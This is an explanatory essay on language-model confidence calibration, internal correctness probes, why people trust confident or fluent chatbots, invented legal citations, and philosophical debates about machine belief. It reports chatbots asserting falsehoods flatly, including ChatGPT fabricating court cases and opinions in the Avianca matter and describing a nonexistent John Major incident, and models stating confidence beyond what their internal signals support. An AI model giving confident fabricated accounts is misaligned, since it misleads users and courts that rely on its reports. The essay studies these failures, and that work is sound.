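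Noticing an error is easier than fixing it. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, and its stated confidence hardly predicted which new answers were right. The probe predicted this somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.61, and a similar probe for Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.77. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the model can produce a better answer.

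### Does confidence change what a model does?

In a companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, measured each model's confidence, then asked the questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

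GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which it had been less confident. Its confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. The option to abstain reduced wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%, but it reduced right answers more, from 63.7% to 30.0%. The prompt encouraged this caution with a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

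To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of them. Steering strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering strongly towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered changed much less, from 59.2% when steered towards low confidence to 53.7% when steered towards high confidence.

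The intervention shows that this direction controls whether Gemma answers, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents only confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found the direction by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where the preference was weak, so it probably includes some tendency to abstain. They attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence.

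Whether a model abstains also depends on more than the probability of its chosen answer. In all four models in the main analysis, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it predicted whether an answer was right less well than token probability did. A model can therefore act on a self-assessment that isn't especially accurate.

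### Is the signal unused or only partly used?

Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain accurate information about their own reliability but don't use it in their confidence ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect a genuine evaluation of the answer. Comparing how the researchers obtained the ratings and how well calibrated the models were at the start could help in choosing between these views.

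| Study | Main models | When the model rates itself | Calibration error before any intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Base models, 7–8 billion parameters | Before answering | 0.15 to 0.36 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chat models, 3 billion parameters | After answering | 0.17 to 0.57 |
| Kumaran and colleagues, on ratings | Gemma 3 27B, a chat model | After answering | 0.12 |

Gemma was larger and better calibrated than most of the other models, so its ratings were more likely to be useful. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error varied widely across the three studies. The chat version's error was 0.06 with Kumaran and colleagues' ten phrases and 0.647 when Zhao and colleagues tested it on PopQA. The base version's error was 0.36 in Miao and Ungar's mathematics test.

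Differences in questions and prompts must account for much of that range. A model that rates nearly every answer highly looks well calibrated if it usually gets the questions right and badly calibrated if it usually gets them wrong. Even the low calibration error of 0.06 came with an AUROC of only 0.65. Prompts affect abstention too. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, the wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma. But 13 of 20 paraphrases made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when the required level was 100%.

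The two accounts also differ in when the model rates its confidence. Miao and Ungar studied ratings made before answering, when a model can only estimate its chances on a type of problem. Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings made afterwards, when it can check whether a particular answer fits the question. A failure to use the available information in one case therefore doesn't rule out real self-evaluation in the other.

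Most plausibly, stated confidence draws on a real evaluation but loses much of the information in it and often adds an upward bias. Kumaran and colleagues' results support this. The probe predicted which errors Gemma would reject far better than Gemma's ratings did, and the researchers also found information about correctness at positions where steering did not affect the rating. The circuit Zhao and colleagues found may be the source of the bias. A direct test would apply all three methods to one model with the same questions and prompt, which none of these studies did.

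Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether models have metacognition, the ability to monitor their own knowledge and thinking. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which models showed something like it, and others that found the models' confidence judgements far from effective. Even if models have an internal signal of this kind, it might not amount to understanding.

### Errors that look like knowledge

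A probe that predicts accuracy may be detecting something that usually accompanies accuracy. To investigate this, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models to predict their success on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering (*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, September 2026). They kept whole topics out of the training data to test the predictions on unfamiliar ones.

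Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation on the held-out topics was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from the change in method, because the first figure uses numbers that the models wrote and the second uses a trained probe. An untrained probe could not serve as a baseline because its scores would be arbitrary.

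They then compared two properties of each answer. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how strongly the model concentrated its probability on any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's probabilities ÷ the largest possible entropy)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one option. The table shows three illustrative cases for a question with four options.

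| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The model is equally consistent in the last two cases, although it is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. A signal that tracks consistency can detect when a model's answers vary, but it can't distinguish a consistent error from knowledge.

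On science and medicine, most of the trained models behaved this way. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, predicted success correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was still high because a capable model's consistent answers are usually right. But Qwen was also confident about many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted a success rate below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

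In arithmetic, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out arithmetic topics were much closer to the training topics than the medical ones were. Across the experiments, the models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and mostly for questions similar to their training questions.

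Some of Miao and Ungar's correlation of 0.80 could therefore come from consistency, though it is still evidence of information about accuracy on their test questions. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that predictions became much less reliable on some new kinds of task. To tell a signal of accuracy from a signal of consistency, researchers need to test probes on questions that a model consistently gets wrong, in subjects far from the probe's training data.

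The 2026 work on activations also covers only small and mid-sized open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Kumaran and colleagues tested abstention in larger models, including GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek, but did not steer those models. The most capable models may have better internal signals, since Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with size. They may also need such signals more, because GPT-6.2 Astra repeated nearly all its errors when Kelly's team asked the same easy questions again, and a signal based on consistency would miss such errors.

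## Why do people believe confident machines?

A chatbot's users have to judge its answers mostly by their wording. People tend to believe those who sound sure, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It often works with human speakers, because people usually sound surer about things they know, and someone who is confidently wrong too often loses credibility.

Suppose a colleague answers 100 questions, half of them flatly and half with "I think". The colleague gets 45 of the flat answers right and 30 of the hedged ones. A listener who accepts only the flat answers will be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who accepts everything. Suppose a chatbot also gets 75 questions right but answers all 100 flatly. The colleague's tone separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70, while the chatbot's tone does no better than chance, at 0.5. A listener who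 has learned from colleagues to expect 90% accuracy from flat answers will trust the chatbot too much. Real chatbots can come close to this, partly because human raters favour unhedged statements in training. Most of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test had no hedge.

Fluent writing misleads readers in a similar way. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) draws on psychological research showing that people often judge whether a statement is true partly by how easily they can process it. Writing professional-sounding prose on a technical subject used to take some expertise, so readers could infer something about the writer from it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which a signal is hard enough to send that only people with the relevant quality send it. Language models can easily produce such prose on any subject, so readers can no longer use it to tell experts from everyone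 else.

People also infer one ability from another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is finicky about correcting grammar, whom you might also expect to be good at constructing sentences, even if you had never asked about it. People form beliefs about language models in the same way, but a model that solves olympiad problems may still miscount the objects in a picture. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

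### ELIZA

People credited computers with understanding long before chatbots could answer factual questions. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what the user typed and replied according to simple rules (Pantsar and Fabry, *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, 2024). If it found no keyword, it made a generic remark. Its most famous version imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to keep talking by reflecting their words back to them.

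ELIZA convinced many people that it was human. Weizenbaum later recalled that even his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The therapist's role suited a program with no knowledge, because it let ELIZA make hardly any claims that users could recognize as false. ELIZA's success therefore had little to do with confident statements, since its users supplied most of the meaning themselves.

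### What models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches its readers. In the study, 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

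In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table compares how well the readers' estimates and the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
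| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of that overestimate. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were probably wrong more often than readers had reason to expect. This doesn't explain why readers were so poor at identifying the wrong answers.

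Knowing more about a subject didn't clearly help. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But these were laypeople rating themselves, so the result is weak evidence about real experts. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

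Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the explanations were so uninformative partly because the model writes them after giving its answer. Once it has written "The answer is A", it predicts text that fits, so it produces an argument for A whether or not A is right. They compare this to people's tendency to see more merit in an option once they have chosen it.

In the second experiment, with 179 other participants, the researchers had the models express one of three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") at one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third kind gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

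Longer explanations made readers more confident. The Bayes factor for a difference in confidence was 25 between long and short explanations, and more than 100 between short explanations and none. Yet the extra text didn't help readers spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers used length as a shortcut, and they note a similar bias in academic peer review, where longer reviews seem more persuasive even when they contain the same information.

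### Do hedges help?

For all three models, readers trusted answers that began "I am sure" the most, those that began "I am somewhat sure" less, and those that began "I am not sure" the least. But the hedges in this experiment were unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so they lowered trust in right answers as well as wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of better-placed hedges by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability, with "not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for middling and "sure" for high. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This was a simulation, since nobody in the study used a chatbot that hedged selectively. It also relied on informative token probabilities, and hedges based on the stated confidence of the chatbots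 in Lee's study would have helped much less.

Even well-placed hedges did not make people's answers more accurate, because most participants knew too little to improve on an answer they had reason to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, participants read the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or leave the question open.

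### Conversational style

A conversational style can make a chatbot's false claims more believable, even when they are absurd. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. McVerry reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026) that people who got more conversational replies found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that the conversational style weakened the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

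Studies disagree about whether warmth and politeness make people more likely to believe a chatbot's errors. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm chatbot increased reliance by making people agree more with its wrong answers. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes a Purdue University study that found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. It also reports that people were more inclined to trust the answers because they were polite and well written. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. Warmth, politeness and conversational style are different, and it isn't clear which matters most.

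### Invented court citations

In 2023 two New York lawyers opposed a motion to dismiss a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. They had used ChatGPT for their research, and their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers at first stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

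Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case if a court has found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
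| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

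New cases seem to be becoming less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures may still rise, because Charlotin adds cases as they come to light. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, but it held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline and doesn't consider the problem a major one, because there are so few cases overall.

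Newer models do not necessarily invent fewer legal citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) at Princeton had several models write documents like those that courts had flagged, then checked the more than 8,000 case citations in them. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than that of a GPT-4o release from August 2024. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about three-quarters of briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one fake. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives lawyers more to check. But developers have since replaced GPT-5.1, and some legal tools now connect a chatbot to a database of real cases.

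The court cases don't show how common invented citations are. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. They suggest one possible reason is that humans are bad at citation too, so ordinary mistakes could hide the invented cases. A search for invalid citations would also miss real cases cited for points they don't support, which Hicks lists among the errors that only careful reading can catch.

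The cases show that people filed what a chatbot had written without checking it properly, but they don't prove that a confident tone was to blame. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that lawyers often give lack of time as the reason for not checking.

### Do users learn to discount the tone?

People may keep trusting a chatbot's tone even after they have seen it make confident mistakes or heard about others being misled. When the Avianca case became public, the software developer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against making the same mistake. Two years later, in a post on *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. The decline in 2026 could mean that lawyers have become more careful, but better tools could also explain it.

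Experiments with warnings have had mixed results. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning helped people detect hallucinations without much affecting their trust in the genuine answers. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust.

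Liao and Sundar also tested a button that let people check whether evidence supported the chatbot's reply. Some participants had to click it before they could continue, while for others it was optional. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and nearly half of those given a choice did. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. Since the chatbot gave everyone false information, the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true claims from false ones or just makes them more sceptical of everything.

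A single prompt, or even the 40 answers that Steyvers and colleagues' participants read, can't show what people learn from months of daily use. Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that people's habits differ widely. Many of their participants relied on the chatbot's wrong answers even though they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked and others never did, depending mainly on their own characteristics. Those who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but more careful people may also be more likely to look for a second opinion.

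## If a computer "only thinks" it is intelligent, is it thinking?

"Computers are not intelligent. They only think they are." The joke appears without a named author in old collections of computer humour. *one line wisdom*, an undated list headed "Vintage!" on a website of Sapienza University of Rome, includes it. The list also mentions the Pentium, which Intel launched in 1993, so it can't be much older than that, though the joke may be. Another collection credits the joke to "Anonymous".

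The second sentence seems to contradict the first. If computers think they are intelligent, then they think, and thinking sounds like a kind of intelligence.

### The argument in the joke

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers think that they are intelligent.
2. Whatever thinks that it is intelligent thinks.
3. Whatever thinks has some intelligence.
4. So computers have some intelligence.

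The second premise is hard to deny. Descartes made a similar point in the seventeenth century when he argued that someone deceived about everything else must still be thinking to be deceived. There is also a more direct argument for the conclusion. To judge yourself intelligent, you need some idea of yourself and of what intelligence is. Having those ideas seems to take intelligence, even if the judgement is wrong.

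Yet "Bob isn't intelligent, he only thinks he is" doesn't sound contradictory. It means Bob is less intelligent than he thinks, and even a dull person has enough intelligence to overestimate it. People who call a person unintelligent mean that the person has low intelligence, but when they call a computer unintelligent, they often mean it has none. The joke is contradictory only in this second sense. In the first sense, it would be an ordinary complaint about overconfidence, and a fair one, since language models often overestimate their abilities.

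The rest of the argument depends on what counts as thinking. If very simple machines can think, the third premise looks doubtful, but if only sophisticated ones can, the first premise needs evidence.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought even a thermostat could have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes a story the philosopher John Searle liked to tell, in which he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold or just right. For Searle, this was a favourite example of exaggerated claims about computers.

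In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) admits that he chose the thermostat as an example partly to provoke, and that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand one. He also chose it because its simplicity makes clear what ascribing a belief involves. The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes to it one of three beliefs at a time, and the goal that the room should be OK.

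He then checks whether these beliefs are consistent, come from observation or reasoning, change sensibly over time, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. There should also be no more of them than the behaviour requires. The thermostat passes, except that it does no reasoning. A stone gets no beliefs because they wouldn't help to explain anything it does. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but it is hard to find any beliefs to give it, so complexity isn't the test.

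Describing machines as having beliefs becomes more useful when something breaks. McCarthy's house once got too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was too cold. A stuck valve had actually kept a controller from turning off the hot water. McCarthy saw no reason to say the system knew it couldn't turn the water off. A better system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would report failures.

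If a thermostat has beliefs, then believing something takes almost no intelligence, and the third premise fails. McCarthy would accept this. He ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and refuses to argue with anyone who says that a machine must also be able to do something else before it can have any.

A machine as simple as this could "think it is intelligent" only in a sense that implies almost nothing about its intelligence. Imagine a box with a lamp labelled "I am intelligent". If the lamp is always on, saying that the box has a belief explains nothing, as with the stone. Suppose instead that the box marks its own answers to a set of puzzles, lights the lamp if more than half are right, and then moves on to harder puzzles. Its state now depends on a fact about itself and guides what it does, so by McCarthy's criteria it could have a belief about itself. But the word "intelligent" comes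 from whoever labelled the lamp, and the box need not understand it. McCarthy makes the same point about the thermostat, which can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold".

### Thinking about oneself

A person who believes they are intelligent is doing more than a lamp does when it lights up. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses whether a machine could ever be "the subject of its own thought". Turing lists this among the things people said no machine would do, along with falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream.

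Turing replied that the question makes sense only if a machine has thoughts about something. But people who work with machines do speak of the subject matter of a machine's operations. If a machine is solving *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0, that equation is its subject matter. In this sense a machine can also be its own subject matter, such as when it helps to write its own programs or predicts how a change to its structure would affect it.

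The joke requires a computer to have an opinion of itself, which is more than having itself as its subject matter. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions that a machine can run, can translate its own code without having any opinion of itself.

McCarthy distinguishes several levels of self-consciousness. At the lowest, a machine can constantly observe or control certain facts about itself, as people can with the positions of their joints. At the next, it has a term for itself, "I", and treats itself as an object with a location. Then it treats itself as one actor among others. At the highest level, it can apply words such as "believes", "wants" and "can" to itself, remember past situations and imagine future ones. A belief in one's own intelligence seems to belong at this level, because intelligence concerns what one can do in many situations. McCarthy's thermostat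 reaches none of these levels and has no beliefs about its beliefs.

A machine that reached the highest level but misjudged itself would still be doing something sophisticated. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) expected machines to one day form theories, "good or bad", about how they work. He also thought people are only slightly self-aware and most of what they believe about their own minds is guesswork. If he was right, a machine's false theory of itself wouldn't show that it isn't thinking, because people have false theories about themselves too.

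In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a being called a zimbo. Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. A zimbo is a zombie that also monitors its own internal states, including the states that do the monitoring. If someone asks about its experiences, it consults these states and answers as a person would, and it believes it is conscious. Dennett wanted readers to doubt that zombies are possible, since a zimbo would be as sure as they are that it isn't a zombie. Critics reply that a zimbo would still lack conscious experience, whatever it believes.

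Someone could therefore hold that a computer "isn't conscious, it only thinks it is", if unconscious thought is possible. It is much harder to defend the claim that a computer isn't intelligent but only thinks it is. A zimbo has to keep track of its own states, draw conclusions from them and answer unexpected questions about them, and doing this well is a form of intelligence. So the joke contradicts itself if "think" means what it means for people, but not if the word is used as McCarthy used it for thermostats.

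### Is "think" only a manner of speaking?

One could reply that computers don't literally think anything. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in Paris without concluding that the phone has a mind.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. He said the same would be true of other people, but instead of arguing about whether they think, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

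Turing suggested questioning the machine, as examiners do to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. In his imaginary dialogue, an examiner asks a poet why their sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The poet replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing expected most people who shared Jefferson's view to abandon it if a machine could sustain such a conversation. Chatbots can now discuss a sonnet like this, but philosophers still disagree about whether they think.

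Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what something will do. One can use the laws of physics, or assume that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. The third way, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This is the practical way to predict a chess program's moves, because a player doesn't need to read the code to work out what someone who wanted to win would do. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this approach reliably predicts a great deal of what it does, and there is no further question of whether it really has them.

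This view doesn't attribute beliefs to everything. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. That correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anyone could predict this without mentioning beliefs. Dennett treats thermostats as a minimal case. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank, so little about it ties its states to temperature in particular. As a system gains more ways to sense and act, fewer situations fit its internal states, and it becomes clearer what they are about.

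Searle rejected Dennett's whole approach. He thought a theory of mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory which denies this refutes itself. Dennett's defenders can answer that the difference is real but one of degree. They then face a harder problem with chatbots, which is deciding what behaviour to count. A chatbot's behaviour is mostly text, and because it learned from text by people who had beliefs, it would talk as if it had beliefs whether or not it did.

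### Saying, representing and believing

Saying that a language model "thinks it is intelligent" could mean three things. The first is that the model produces the sentence "I am intelligent", which shows very little because a one-line program can print the same sentence.

The model might also have an internal state that represents the claim, but a model can represent a claim without accepting it. For example, to answer questions about a story in which the Moon is made of cheese, a model has to represent that claim in some form, and it can still represent the claim as false.

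To believe the claim, the model would have to treat it as true and let that affect what it does. The usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work well on a model. Researchers can offer a person a bet that pays a dollar if a claim is true and see whether they take it, but a model can't collect the dollar, and the offer may not influence it. Researchers can, however, inspect and change a model's activations, which they can rarely do with a brain. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore suggests looking for an internal marker of truth that meets four conditions, each a matter of degree.

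| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marker is usually right about settled facts that the model should know | Other properties, such as being easy to verify online, often go with truth |
| Coherence | Reworded and logically related sentences get compatible verdicts | "Most Westerners believe this" can be coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same marker works across different subjects | The direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities |
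| Use | The model relies on the marker when it produces text | Nobody knows in general how a model combines its beliefs with everything else |

One team built probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

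Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it, which is called steering. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. This is a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein.

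The claim "I am intelligent" is hard to test in this way because accuracy can only be measured against settled facts, and whether a model is intelligent is as disputed as free will. Researchers would first have to find a marker of belief that worked for settled facts and show that it also worked for other subjects. Only then could they use it to test the model's claims about itself. They would also want to know how the belief affects the model's behavior. If strengthening it made the model attempt harder tasks and ask for less help, that would be far better evidence of belief than the model's statement alone.

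The internal signals of correctness that researchers have found partly meet the criteria of accuracy and use, but they meet uniformity less well. They also concern particular answers, and a model could have good information about each of its answers without having any opinion about its own intelligence.

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is misguided to look for beliefs in language models. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text. This answers the objection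 but doesn't prove that models have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that perhaps no model meets their conditions for belief.

### Who is "I"?

Even if a model has beliefs, the "I" in its replies may not refer to the model. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" is neither lying nor mistaken, and a chatbot that says "I am intelligent" may likewise be saying what suits its character, a helpful assistant.

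They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player has it generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. It had never settled on one. "I have thought of an object" was the right thing for the character to say, and no state of the model made it true. (A reasoning model could avoid this by writing an object down before the game starts, if the software keeps that text.)

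The role-play view explains why a chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence. A few lines of instruction can turn a modest assistant into a boastful one without changing the model's abilities. But the view leaves open whether something behind the character has beliefs. An actor needs to know some medicine to play a doctor convincingly through a long consultation, and a model needs information about what is true to play a reliable assistant. That information could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions even if the character's remarks about its own mind are only role-play.

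The view also gives the joke a consistent reading. The character thinks it is intelligent in the way that Hamlet thinks his uncle is a murderer, and no one concludes from the play that ink and paper can think. But a chatbot's character also solves new problems, which Hamlet can't do, and the system that plays the character must have whatever ability this requires.

### Are chatbots indifferent to the truth?

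Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, gave a harsher account than role play in 2024. They argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who says that a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

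Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from designers who built it to produce text that seems human. They call speech that is merely indifferent to truth "soft" bullshit, and speech that is also intended to mislead people about what the speaker is up to "hard" bullshit. The hard kind is closer to Frankfurt's own account, in which the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). Hicks, Humphries and Slater are sure that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They think it may also produce the hard kind, because it presents itself as someone with beliefs and purposes, but they accept that this depends on disputed views about the mind.

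"ChatGPT is Bullshit" argues that "bullshit" is a better term than "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. According to the paper, a model produces true and false statements in the same way, so it is bullshitting even when it is right.

Fisher agrees with much of this but doubts that a machine without a mind can be indifferent. Even if indifference is only the lack of an attitude, a bullshitter has to say something, and on the standard view saying something requires intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without referring to mental states, as answering a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true.

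Under this definition, bullshitting is a problem that developers can fix. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 and a soaked, smiling Major. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an incident. Other users could still get false accounts, so the change was unreliable. But Fisher argues that a system which checked its answers against outside sources would no longer be bullshitting, even if the sources were poor and some answers were false. People who sincerely repeat what they read in a bad newspaper aren't bullshitting either.

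Fisher wrote that, as far as anyone knew, language models did not assess the truth of their output. The later finding that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its own answers unprompted complicates this. Fisher's definition doesn't say how good the assessment has to be, so a check inside the model could count, as could one against outside sources. But this evaluation comes after the answer, which a user may already have read by then.

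Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the truth but doesn't let it affect what they say, so a model can still fit the description if it has an internal signal of the truth that doesn't affect its output. A model that contains good evidence that its answer is wrong, but states the answer flatly anyway, fits better than a model with no such evidence. By the same reasoning, the description fits less well when training ties the output to the truth. Rewards for correct answers do this for what a model says, and rewards for accurate confidence do it for the confidence it expresses. Hicks, Humphries and Slater described ChatGPT as a system designed to sound convincing, which is an incomplete description of models whose developers also train them on problems with checkable answers.

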